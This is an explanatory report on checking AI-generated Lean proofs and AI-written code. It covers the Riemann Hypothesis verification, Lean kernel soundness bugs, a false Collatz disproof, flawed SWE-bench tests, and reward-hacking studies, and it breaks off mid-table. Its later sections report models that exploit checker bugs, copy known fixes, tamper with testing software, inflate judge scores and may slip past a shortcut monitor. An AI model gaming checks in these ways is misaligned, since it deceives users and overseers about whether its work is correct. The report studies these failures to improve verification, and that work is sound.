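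Natural numbers in Lean start at 0, so the second condition excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on. The third excludes the one point where the zeta function isn't defined. Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns the zeta function an artificial value at that point.

A tiny change could ruin this definition. If *n* could be any complex number, every *s* would equal −2(*n* + 1) for some *n*, so the second condition would exclude every zero. The "hypothesis" would then be trivially true, and the kernel would rightly accept a very short proof of it.

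In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College warns readers to test AI-generated Lean code before relying on it. He asks whether the statement is correct, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. In their joint statement of 21 November, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities go through these four questions and express "full confidence" that the proof is correct.

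### The checks, step by step

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland (2026), is the most detailed record. The version dated 22:05 UTC on the day of the release lists the following checks.

1. He compiled all 175,187 files without an error. Compiling normally sends every proof through the kernel, but it also runs code from the files. cr.yp.to's *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) warns that malicious code anywhere in Lean or in a project can spoil the verification or destroy files.
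2. He listed the axioms behind the five main theorems, which include the Riemann Hypothesis. They use only Lean's three standard ones. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other, the second lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty type, and the third lets a proof treat equivalent objects as equal. If Alpöge's code had assumed the hypothesis as an extra axiom, or left a gap with Lean's placeholder `sorry`, it would have appeared in this list.
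3. He confirmed that 8,322 compiled Mathlib files and 378 files from other libraries matched the official copies byte for byte. Someone who altered Mathlib's definition of the zeta function could otherwise have proved an easier theorem with the same name.
4. He replayed every file in Lean's kernel. The replay submits the compiled declarations to the kernel again, in case code in a file had slipped one in without a check.
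5. He used an exported copy of the whole proof, a text file of about 62 gigabytes. The export is inert, meaning that it lists definitions and terms but includes nothing for a computer to run.
6. He ran independent checkers on the export.
7. He compared the statements. A separate "challenge" file imports only Mathlib and states the five theorems with `sorry` in place of the proofs. A comparison tool then checks that the export proves these same theorems, with the same definitions behind them.

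A user who checks the exported file has to trust only the checker, the comparison and the machine they run on, not the steps that produced the file. Malicious code could have tampered with the compiler or even the export, but this wouldn't matter if the file contains a valid proof of the right statement.

| Checker | What it read | Result by 22:05 UTC on 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel | Compiled files, one at a time | Accepted all 175,187 |
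| lean4lean | Compiled files, one at a time | Accepted all 175,187, five of them only after Sutherland raised a step limit |
| nanoda, written in Rust | Full export | Accepted in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, current version | Full export | Accepted in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| con-leche and con-ron, older versions supplied with Lean | Full export | Declined |
| Lean's kernel | Full export | Still running |

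The five files that exceeded lean4lean's limit contain proofs that take a long calculation to check. The older versions of con-leche and con-ron declined because they don't support one kind of definition the proof uses. This incompleteness only delayed a verdict, and Sutherland stresses that it was not a rejection.

The Lean and Mathlib communities included Lean's official kernel and con-ron among the checkers that had accepted the export by 21 November. But *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that Sutherland's own run of the official kernel on the export was still in progress on 22 November. The earlier result may have come from someone else's machine. The discrepancy matters little, since the same kernel had already accepted every file individually.

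Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. This would be a serious weakness if his were the only report, because a system related to the solver helped run the checker. But he published his files and the commands for repeating the checks, and the communities report that dozens of people have compiled the library and produced the same export. The con-leche check takes less than four minutes on a large server with about 50 gigabytes of free memory.

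Head Topics reports that Sutherland also tested whether the theorem could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. This helps check Mathlib's definition, because such proofs would probably fail if the definition were subtly wrong.

### Checkers with their own soundness proofs

Independent checkers protect against bugs in any one program, because a false proof would have to get past all of them. Such bugs had become a pressing concern in the summer of 2026, when AI models helped people find soundness bugs in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. But all these checkers implement Lean's logic, so if that logic allowed a proof of a contradiction, every checker that implemented it correctly would accept the proof.

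In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes how he tried to deal with both problems by asking Claude, on 30 July, to build a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory. If it simplified an expression *e* to *e'*, for example, it also had to prove that the two stood for the same set. Each run would then come with its own justification, so it would not matter whether the checker itself was correct. This version could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra work made it too slow for practical use.

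He then had the checker itself proved correct, the approach Leroy had taken for most of CompCert. De Moura reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that Claude wrote both the new checker, con-leche, and its soundness proof, under heavy supervision by Breitner. The proof shows that any collection of declarations con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In this model, each statement corresponds to a set that has an element if the statement is true and is empty if it is false. A proof of a false statement would have to be an element of an empty set, so con-leche can't accept one.

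The soundness proof therefore rules out both programming mistakes in the checker's algorithm and contradictions in the logic it implements, assuming that the set theory used for the model is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that a consistent system as strong as Lean's can't prove its own consistency.

The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program and the software that supports it while it runs could also have bugs. Breitner reduced this risk with con-ron, a translation of con-leche into Rust. He used AI to translate it and a tool called Aeneas to prove that the Rust version follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug could let a false proof pass both checkers only if the Lean and Rust compilers shared it, which de Moura considers very unlikely.

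These checks are partly circular. Claude helped to find the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and also wrote one of the programs that checked it. Lean's official kernel, which people were worried about, checked con-leche's soundness proof, so a kernel bug could in principle have let a faulty soundness proof through. Even then, a false proof of the hypothesis would also have had to exploit an actual mistake in con-leche and get past nanoda, which doesn't rely on that soundness proof. The soundness proof therefore adds confidence, but it works best alongside independent checkers.

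Verification didn't make con-leche slow. On all of Mathlib it executes about 0.69 times as many instructions as the official kernel.

### The cost of finding and the cost of checking

The timeline of Alpöge and Claude's work spans 41 days, about 2,100 times as long as nanoda's run and 18,000 times as long as con-leche's. These ratios compare elapsed time on very different machines, and both the 41 days and the run times leave out a lot.

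The 41-day figure doesn't account for the computing power Claude used. In the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Persiflage (2026) is unsure how much of Alpöge's success to attribute to his skill with AI and how much to better models and more computing power. The figure also leaves out an earlier attempt. In August Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, though it raised the share of zeros proven to satisfy it from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. According to Scientific American, that attempt used 60 subordinate agents and went through 650 unsuccessful ideas. The mathematician James Maynard said in the magazine that he saw no way for those approaches to reach the hypothesis itself. It is unclear whether they contributed anything to the later proof. Alpöge and Claude could also draw on more than a century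 of other people's number theory.

The checkers' times leave out the work of writing a proof that a kernel can read, which used to be the slowest part. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres. After four years, twelve referees said they were 99% certain that it was correct. According to Xataka, Hales then began a project to formalize the proof in January 2003 and completed it in August 2014. Alpöge's library was public four days after the last date in his timeline. Formalization is part of the solver's work, so an untrusted AI system can do it.

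Checking also depends on work people did in advance. Mathlib has about 2.5 million lines, a seventh of the size of Alpöge's library, and volunteers have been building it for most of a decade. Programmers had to write the kernels and the comparison tools, and con-leche was ready only weeks before the proof appeared. All this took a lot of work, but people can reuse the tools and the library for the next theorem.

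Larger proofs take more work to check. De Moura mentions one Lean project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of more than a billion. He says the current way of running external checkers won't scale to projects that large, because it exports and checks everything from the beginning. The Lean developers are working on checkers that would recheck only what has changed.

On the day of Alpöge's release, an announcement of another claimed proof, by Alessandro Masullo, appeared on the mathematician Ravi Vakil's blog. thezvi describes the work as a 940-page manuscript that Masullo considers far from ready. The manuscript is less than half a percent as long as Claude's written draft, but without a formal version, specialists would have to check it by reading it.

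### The Clay Institute's position

The Lean proof covers the Riemann Hypothesis and the same statement for all Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. Mathematicians have conjectured similar statements for much broader families, which the verified theorems don't settle. Alpöge expects to extend the method to some of them. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft explanation of the mathematics.

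The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the hypothesis as "Unsolved" on 22 November, the day after the joint statement. Formal verification alone is not enough under its rules. According to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, a solution must appear in a qualifying outlet, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. Even if a paper had come out immediately, the institute could not have considered awarding the prize before late 2028.

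## The false Collatz disproof and the Navier–Stokes proof: what an accepted proof can fail to show

Four months before the Riemann proof, Lean accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean that he had produced with AI assistance. It had no gaps marked `sorry`, but it proved nothing about the conjecture because it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel.

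skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, reproduces long extracts from the account by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of *False*, a statement that should have no proof at all. Every other statement follows from *False*, so the same bug could have "proved" the conjecture just as easily. The Lean developers posted a repair one hour after Gopinathan's report and released it the same day.

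### Two unrelated bugs

Lean users can define new kinds of objects by listing the ways to build them. A list of numbers, for example, is either empty or a number followed by a list. Such definitions can be nested, as when a family tree is defined as a person together with a list of family trees. To process a nested definition, the kernel generates a simpler helper definition. Some definitions have an extra ingredient that their parts never use, and the kernel left this ingredient out of the helper definition. It then checked only the helper definition, so it missed any meaningless expression used as that ingredient.

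This was a programming mistake, not a contradiction in Lean's logic. Ordinary Lean code couldn't trigger it, because an earlier stage of Lean checks the ingredient too. To trigger it, someone had to write a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel.

The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the independent Rust checker that later accepted the Riemann proof. nanoda checked the position that the kernel skipped, but it had a different bug. When an expression took a component out of a structure, such as the first half of a pair, the old nanoda didn't confirm that the structure was of the stated kind. The disproof put an expression that misstated the structure's kind in the position that the kernel skipped. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and a repair was available a week before Gopinathan's report. Lean's public tests for checkers include *Test "nested-unused-param"*,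 a file with such an expression in that position, which every checker must reject.

Accounts differ on how the disproof came about. According to de Moura, Kumar thinks the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, by two formal-methods specialists named Max and Thomas, describes the disproof as a cheeky stunt. Kumar was launching a company that uses Candle, a proof checker with its own correctness proof, which he co-wrote. Max and Thomas add that anyone who reviewed the disproof, including Claude, could find the cheat. The episode shows that one file can exploit two checkers at once, but on their account it isn't an example of a model deceiving its user.

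### What the later audits found

The Collatz bug was one of several. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin had used GPT-5.6 Sol to help find another bug, and the developers fixed it on 22 July. *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), the notes for the next major release, lists twelve changes to make the kernel safer. Five of them, including the two July repairs, fixed definite soundness problems, and a sixth fixed a possible one.

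Most of these problems didn't affect people who used Comparator, the recommended tool for checking an untrusted proof against a trusted statement. The Collatz bug and one other did affect them, unless they also ran an external checker such as nanoda.

In September the developers repaired three more routes to a proof of *False*. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three, using the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes them:

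- The kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons and combined them, so its answer to a question could depend on what it had compared before. A carefully written file used this to create a definition whose parts disagreed.
- When the kernel couldn't work out whether an expression was a statement, it treated it as if it weren't one, and skipped a safeguard.
- Lean keeps a 32-bit count of the references to each object in memory. A file could push this count past its limit and corrupt the kernel's memory, on machines with at least 18 gigabytes free.

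| Bug | Lean's kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collatz disproof | Accepted a false proof | Only the old version accepted it | Had the same bug |
| Stored comparisons | Accepted a false proof | Rejected it | Not reported |
| Skipped safeguard | Accepted a false proof | Accepted it too | Probably unaffected |
| Overflowing count | Accepted a false proof | Unaffected | Not reported |

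In each case, at least one up-to-date checker probably gave the right verdict, but no checker did so every time. lean4lean had the Collatz bug because that part of its design was copied from the official kernel.

Some faults lie outside the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, presents a nonsensical proof next to Lean's blue check marks. The proof exploits a function that cuts pieces out of text, and the company stresses that the kernel's soundness was not at issue. Lean also now requires a recent version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, because bugs in older versions can produce unsound results in rare cases. The trusted base therefore extends well beyond the few thousand lines people usually call "the kernel".

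### When the solver searches for whatever passes

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual argument for independent checkers, which is that programmers have written Lean kernels in several languages and a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another. If two checkers each wrongly accept one faulty proof in a thousand, and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only one faulty proof in a million. A mathematician who makes an honest mistake is very unlikely to produce a faulty proof that both accept.

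These odds are much worse against a solver that makes many attempts and keeps whatever passes. After three million different faulty proofs, the chance that at least one has passed both checkers is about 95%. A capable solver can also do better than random attempts by studying the checkers and combining their bugs, as in the Collatz disproof. The main question is then whether *any* false proof can pass all the checkers, however rare such proofs are. Adding another checker still helps, because the same file must pass it too. But users have to keep every checker up to date, and the checkers need to differ in more than their programming language.

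Training can push a model towards this kind of search without anyone intending it. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion started by Rute (2025), Niels Voss recalls an example from April 2025. Wang Jingting noticed that some proofs in the paper on DeepSeek-Prover V2, a model for writing Lean proofs, were invalid. In an old version of Lean, a search command that failed could silently fill the gap with `sorry`, so rewarding a model for proofs without an error message would also reward it for using that command. Listing the axioms would have exposed the gap.

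Max and Thomas have bet $256 on whether something more serious will happen within a year. Max wins if an AI-generated Lean proof passes Comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers examine it, and its flaw still takes at least 48 hours to discover. He expects companies to train models heavily on Lean and those models to cheat. He is also unsure whether OpenAI's people looked for the bugs they reported or found some of them because a model had exploited them during training.

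Thomas, who reviews Lean code for a living, also expects cheating but thinks experts will catch it quickly. For example, writing out the malformed Collatz definition as ordinary source code produces an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Investigators can try many such tests, and a trick that gets past the kernel has to pass all of them to go unnoticed. His argument is strongest for a suspicious file of modest size. He too worries about a small exploit inside a huge proof, and models can now produce millions of lines.

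### The Navier–Stokes proof

Even if every checker works perfectly, readers can misunderstand what a proof establishes. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians want to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that the equations make its speed infinite somewhere within a finite time. OpenAI claimed to have proved that it can.

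An internal language model at OpenAI generated the proof. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof came less than a day after two mathematicians had used AI to produce a blowup for a fluid without friction, a major step towards the full result. The timing led to a heated dispute between the two groups. Mathematicians were still trying to follow OpenAI's argument at the end of October.

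#### A Lean proof that differs from the paper

OpenAI published a paper along with Lean code that it described as a formalization of the paper's results. On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that the code isn't a faithful translation of the paper, so Lean accepting the code doesn't guarantee that the paper's proof is correct.

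Their example is an estimate in Lemma 8.6, where the paper claims more than the Lean code proves. This can happen without damaging the theorem. Suppose a paper claims that an error is at most 1/*n*², while the Lean version proves only that it is at most 1/*n*. If the rest of the Lean proof needs only 1/*n*, the final theorem is sound. The 1/*n*² claim may still be false, and a mathematician who relies on it in later work could reach a false result. The team also asked OpenAI's own ChatGPT-6 about the lemma, and its answer supported their concern, but this adds little to their case because a model's agreement is far weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the two estimates.

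The mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the result. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's. OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. If so, Lean has checked one, but the one in the paper still needs a referee, and readers who want to understand why the theorem is true will naturally turn to the paper. Kevin Buzzard told a Royal Society meeting on 29 October that the AI labs are doing only one part of the job.

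#### An easier problem than the one mathematicians meant

A separate dispute concerns the problem itself. Charles Fefferman's official statement, written in 2000, offers four options, and a proof of any one of them counts as a solution. OpenAI's proof addresses option C, which allows an external force to act on the fluid. Simplified, the two versions at issue are:

- **With a force (option C):** there is a smooth starting flow *u* and a smooth force *f* such that the flow blows up.
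- **Without a force:** there is a smooth starting flow *u* that blows up when *f* = 0.

The second statement implies the first, because zero is one possible choice of *f*. The converse is false, so whoever proves option C can choose a force that does much to cause the blow-up. Howlett reports that most experts had the version without a force in mind. They wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up through its own motion.

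On 18 September three mathematicians posted a proof that the blowup in OpenAI's solution disappears when the force is removed. OpenAI's method therefore can't settle the version without a force unless somebody adds a completely new idea. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago considers the Clay problem settled but says that "the most important problem is unsolved." It is now a serious possibility that fluids can blow up only with a carefully designed force.

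OpenAI's model answered the question as written, since option C is in the official text. Defenders of the version with a force include Diego Córdoba, who developed the approach behind the result with Luis Martínez-Zoroa and points out that every fluid we know of is under some external force. But the force in the proof is unlike anything that occurs in nature. A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes option C, but not that option C was the right question to ask.

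### Four kinds of failure

An accepted proof can mislead people in four ways, and machines are much better at detecting some of them than others.

| Failure | Example | What a machine can do | What a person must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty checker | The Collatz disproof | Run other checkers, which may reject the proof | Whether the checkers are current and different enough |
| Wrong formal statement | A version of the Riemann Hypothesis that excludes every zero | Test whether known consequences follow | Whether the statement means what people intended |
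| Hidden assumptions | An undisclosed axiom | List the axioms and compare the theorem with a trusted statement | Whether a disclosed assumption is acceptable |
| Checked proof differs from the one presented | Lemma 8.6 | Point out passages that may not match | Whether the two arguments are the same |

Hidden assumptions are the easiest to detect, but a user needs more than one test to detect them all. Rute mentions contradictory conditions placed above a theorem. Suppose the lines above it assume that a number *n* is less than 5 and greater than 7. No such number exists, so any conclusion follows. These conditions won't appear in the list of axioms, because they are part of the theorem's statement. Comparator detects them because the theorem no longer matches the trusted version.

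The list of axioms also reveals other shortcuts. The Lean command `native_decide` accepts the result of a compiled program without the kernel repeating the calculation, so trusting the proof means trusting the whole compiler too. Boris Alexeev admits in Rute's discussion that he had posted proofs without knowing that they used it. The AI company Harmonic also used it in its solutions to problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kim Morrison had to review each use by hand and concluded that they were fine.

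A wrong formal statement is harder to detect because the intended meaning exists only in people's heads and in ordinary language. Alexeev thinks this is the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat. Machines can help by running tests like Sutherland's on Mathlib's version of the Riemann Hypothesis. Such a test wouldn't have flagged option C, which is a good statement that many experts found less interesting.

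Terence Tao and his co-authors found that AlphaEvolve exploited evaluators that were too loosely written, a fault people can fix by writing a better specification. In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, reported in the Indian Express article *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, Tao argued that solving problems is only a means to broader ends, and that "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" now harms mathematics. A better specification wouldn't address that concern. Mathematicians chose the Navier–Stokes problem because they expected any solution to teach them how fluids behave, but an AI system can solve the problem as written without teaching them this.

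### Proposed standards for formal statements

Rute made three proposals in an online discussion in December 2025, before the Collatz and Navier–Stokes cases. He wanted clear guidance on what the Lean community expects from someone who claims an important theorem, thorough testing of Comparator before people had to depend on it, and agreed formal statements of open problems. These were suggestions, not adopted rules, but later events support them. The Collatz bug got past Comparator seven months after the discussion. Sutherland's challenge file for the Riemann Hypothesis, which imports only Mathlib, is the kind of agreed target that Rute had asked for.

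Agreed statements take a lot of preparation. Joseph Myers noted that Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures relied on more than 4,000 lines of supporting material that wasn't yet in Mathlib. Before anyone trusts a new definition, somebody should prove enough basic facts about it to show that it behaves as intended. Max and Thomas would have mathematicians treat new definitions with the same suspicion as new axioms. This makes sense for AI-generated proofs, where a model may write thousands of definitions that no person has read. Definitions used only inside the proof can't make a correctly stated theorem false, but those in its statement can change what it means.

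Voss recommends keeping the trusted statement and the untrusted proof in separate files, as the proof assistant Metamath Zero does by design. Code in the proof then can't change the meaning of something in the statement, such as addition. The reader still has to examine the statement and its definitions, but not the proof.

The protection needed also depends on who supplies the proof. Timothy Chow distinguished between a government that wants others to adopt its insecure encryption, an AI model that isn't malicious but is good at finding bugs, and a person who refuses to admit a mistake. He suggested stating which of these a procedure is meant to withstand. An honest author's proof may need only one checker and a careful look at the statement, while a proof from a model trained to get proofs accepted needs several checkers and an inert export.

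Chow also thought famous conjectures were the easier case, because the community can agree on a formal statement in advance. Nobody has done this for an ordinary lemma in a preprint, and the average referee would find it very hard to confirm that the Lean and written versions match. Formalizers can make the comparison easier by linking each lemma in a paper to its counterpart in Lean, as some projects already do, but someone still has to read both versions. Chow suggested setting this problem aside for now, and nine months later Hansen's team ran into it at Lemma 8.6.

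## Code written by AI agents: tests, reviews and specifications as checks

Mathematicians can agree on a formal statement of a famous conjecture before anyone proves it, but programmers rarely have a comparable statement of what their software should do. They describe a task in a few sentences, then test the finished code or ask a colleague to read it. Occasionally they also prove that it meets a formal specification. These checks matter more now that AI agents, which edit and run code on their own, write so much of it.

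Somebody has to write the tests, but running them usually takes seconds or minutes and no human attention. The running time becomes noticeable only at scale. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes running tests as an important bottleneck in training coding agents, which make enormous numbers of attempts.

### Tests that reject correct code

Some of the most closely examined tests belong to SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. A programmer had already fixed each bug and supplied tests with the fix. The AI model gets the report and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Its solution must pass the tests that failed because of the bug and others that check that everything else still works. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

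In February 2026 OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 of those 500 tasks, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation detail that the description didn't ask for. For example, one task asks for a diagram tool to recognize Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails immediately.
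- In 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. One original fix repaired three problems in a function for modular arithmetic. The description mentions only one of them, but the tests check all three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

These tests lack completeness, because they reject correct answers. A model that failed all 82 tasks, which make up 16.4% of the benchmark, could score at most 83.6%, and the best score at the time was already 80.9%. Some models still passed tasks that should have been almost impossible, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In its reasoning on one task, it recalled an option called `edit_only` from the release notes of a later version of the software. The tests required this option, but the task description didn't. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

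The audit doesn't show how often the tests accept wrong code, because OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed, and tests that are too lenient would mostly turn up among the tasks that models pass.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. In July, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. In the online discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, someone who had audited all the tasks estimated that 15–24% are unsolvable, partly because some tests require the exact class names of the original fix.

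The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of all past changes. A copied fix can be correct, so the tests weren't wrong to accept it, but passing them didn't show that the model could have fixed the bug itself.

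### Tests that accept wrong code

For someone who wants to use the code, lenient tests are more dangerous than strict ones. Suppose a model writes 10,000 programs for some task, and only 100 are right. If the tests accept all 100 right programs and 5% of the 9,900 wrong ones, they accept 495 wrong programs, so only 100 of the 595 accepted programs, or 17%, are right.

Generating more candidates raises the chance that at least one program will pass the tests, but it doesn't make a passing program more likely to be right. With 100,000 programs, 1,000 right ones and 4,950 wrong ones pass, so still 17% of the passing programs are right.

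In general, if a share *p* of the candidates are right and the tests accept a share *f* of the wrong ones, the share of accepted programs that are right is *p* / (*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)). To raise it, someone has to improve the tests or the solver:

- If the tests accept only 0.1% of wrong programs, 91% of the accepted programs are right.
- If the model gets 20% of its programs right, the original tests are enough to raise this to 83%.

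If the tests also reject half of the right programs, they accept 50 right ones and 495 wrong ones, so the share of accepted programs that are right falls to 9%. Rejecting right answers always wastes time, but it makes the accepted answers less reliable only when the checker is unsound, meaning that it also accepts some wrong answers.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on two collections of short programming exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. Their models wrote at least 200 programs for each HumanEval exercise and 50 for each MBPP exercise. They used the collections' original tests as the check and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were actually correct.

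Among programs that passed the original tests, those by weaker models were more likely to be wrong. The formula predicts some of this, because a lower *p* means that a smaller share of the accepted programs are right. As a result, several weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. In the example above, a model that is right 1% of the time can reach 17% by retrying, which is still worse than a single attempt by a model that is right 20% of the time.

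Retrying can even do harm, because the tasks that take many attempts tend to be the hard ones. Suppose a user has 100 tasks. On 50 of them the model's first program is always right, and the other 50 are like the example above. After one attempt at each task, the user has about 50 right programs and two or three wrong ones that passed. If the model instead retries every task until a program passes, the user ends up with about 58 right programs and 42 wrong ones, a gain of 8 right programs and 39 wrong ones.

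Whether repeated attempts are worth making depends on how much damage a wrong program does. Stroebl and colleagues gave one point for a right program, nothing if no program passed the tests, and a penalty for a wrong program that passed. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even though they treated computing power as free. With a high enough penalty, it was better not to use a weak model at all. Their models date from 2024 and the exercises are short, so these numbers don't carry over to current agents. But the number of useful attempts is limited for any solver whose checker accepts some wrong answers. With a sound checker, such as a proof kernel, more attempts can only help.

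*Proof-Carrying Cognition*, a newer preprint by Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), looks at a related method in which a judge scores all the candidates and the user keeps the highest-scoring one. In a small experiment, each candidate was a program of a few steps, such as "add 1" or "square", and its true quality was the share of eight examples it got right. A randomly chosen program got about 8% of them right. Picking the best of 2,048 programs by running them raised this to 83%. A sloppy judge, which looked only at which steps a program contained, picked one that got 10% right.

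The sloppy judge chose better programs from about 500 candidates than from 2,048. A larger pool contains more bad programs that happen to have the features the judge scores highly. In a larger version of the experiment, the quality of the chosen program leveled off instead of falling, so the harm depends on the judge's particular flaws.

### What a model learns from its tests

In these examples the model stays the same, and the tests only select from what it produces. Reinforcement learning also uses the test results to change the model, making attempts like those that passed more likely. If 83% of the programs that earn a reward are wrong, as in the example with 595 accepted programs, training will mostly reinforce whatever got the wrong ones accepted.

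In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's AI models, names three qualities that a reward signal needs:

- **Scalability:** the developers can produce the signal cheaply enough for all the attempts that training requires.
- **Faithfulness:** the signal reflects what the user really wants, not some narrow substitute.
- **Robustness:** the signal stays accurate on unusual inputs and while a steadily improving model is trained against it.

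According to the team, most existing checks have only two of three properties, scalability, faithfulness and robustness. Tests are scalable and fairly robust, but cover only a small part of what users want. Language model judges are scalable and can be faithful, but a model in training learns to exploit them. Human experts are faithful and robust, but there are too few of them.

To improve faithfulness, the team had an AI agent inspect training tasks for the kinds of faults that OpenAI's engineers found by hand. Some descriptions referred to private Slack conversations, and some tests required a spelling mistake from the original code. Faulty tasks were especially common among those the model never solved, so a low success rate doesn't necessarily mean that a task is hard.

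The team's main experiment concerns robustness. The developers had already removed later changes from the projects' histories, because these could reveal the fix, and had cut off internet access for tasks that didn't need it. The model still retrieved a copy of the solution in 4.3% of its attempts, and 72% of those passed, compared with 60% of all attempts. It tampered with the testing software in 8.3% of attempts, but only 41% of those passed. The tests therefore gave the model an incentive to look for the solution, but apparently not to tamper.

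The team then added a monitor that reads the log of each attempt, including its commands, network connections and edited files. If the log matches a known kind of shortcut, the model receives a lower reward. At regular intervals during training, a reviewing agent looks for new shortcuts and adds them to the list. These are the results on three versions of SWE-bench:

| Benchmark | Passed the tests, trained without monitor | Passed without a detected shortcut | Passed the tests, trained with monitor | Passed without a detected shortcut |
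|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8% | 36.5% | 65.7% | 65.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5% | 50.7% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 54.0% | 33.4% | 50.4% | 50.3% |

The model trained without the monitor passed the tests on the highest share of tasks on all three benchmarks, but more than half of its successes on SWE-bench Verified involved a detected shortcut.

The improvement may be smaller than it appears in the table. An attempt counts as free of shortcuts if the monitor finds none, and training rewarded the model for not setting off the monitor, so the model may have learned shortcuts that the monitor can't recognize. The figures also don't measure how much of the code was right. A user who only wants a bug fixed may not care whether the agent found the fix online, but an agent that has learned to look for existing fixes will be of little use for a new bug.

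Other checks have similar weaknesses. When the team trained a model to build web pages and judged the results from code and screenshots, the model learned to raise its scores by writing longer and longer code. This stopped when the judge's verdict depended on what happened as a program clicked through the page in a browser. In one of Reddy M and Karmakar's training runs, the score from a fixed judge kept rising while the quality of the programs, measured by running them, fell by 90%. When they kept updating the judge with the results of running a tenth of the programs, quality ended up six times as high as with the fixed judge.

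The Qwen Team concludes that for coding agents, checking has become harder than generating, and that developers have to keep improving the check as the model improves. The second conclusion fits their results well. The first is true only of a check that captures everything the user wants and still works when a model is trained against it. Running the tests is still much easier than writing the fix, but the tests can pass incorrect code, and the developers had to put extra work into the monitor to make up for this.

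### Reviewers can't keep up

A human reviewer can notice things that tests miss, such as code that solves the wrong problem or that nobody will be able to maintain. At most companies, a programmer submits a change as a *pull request*, and a colleague reads it before it becomes part of the program. Reviewing used to take much less time than writing, but an agent might write a change in ten minutes that takes half an hour to review carefully. Better agents widen this gap because they write code faster but don't help people read it faster.

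*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. After ten months, the company was close to its target and attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

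| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
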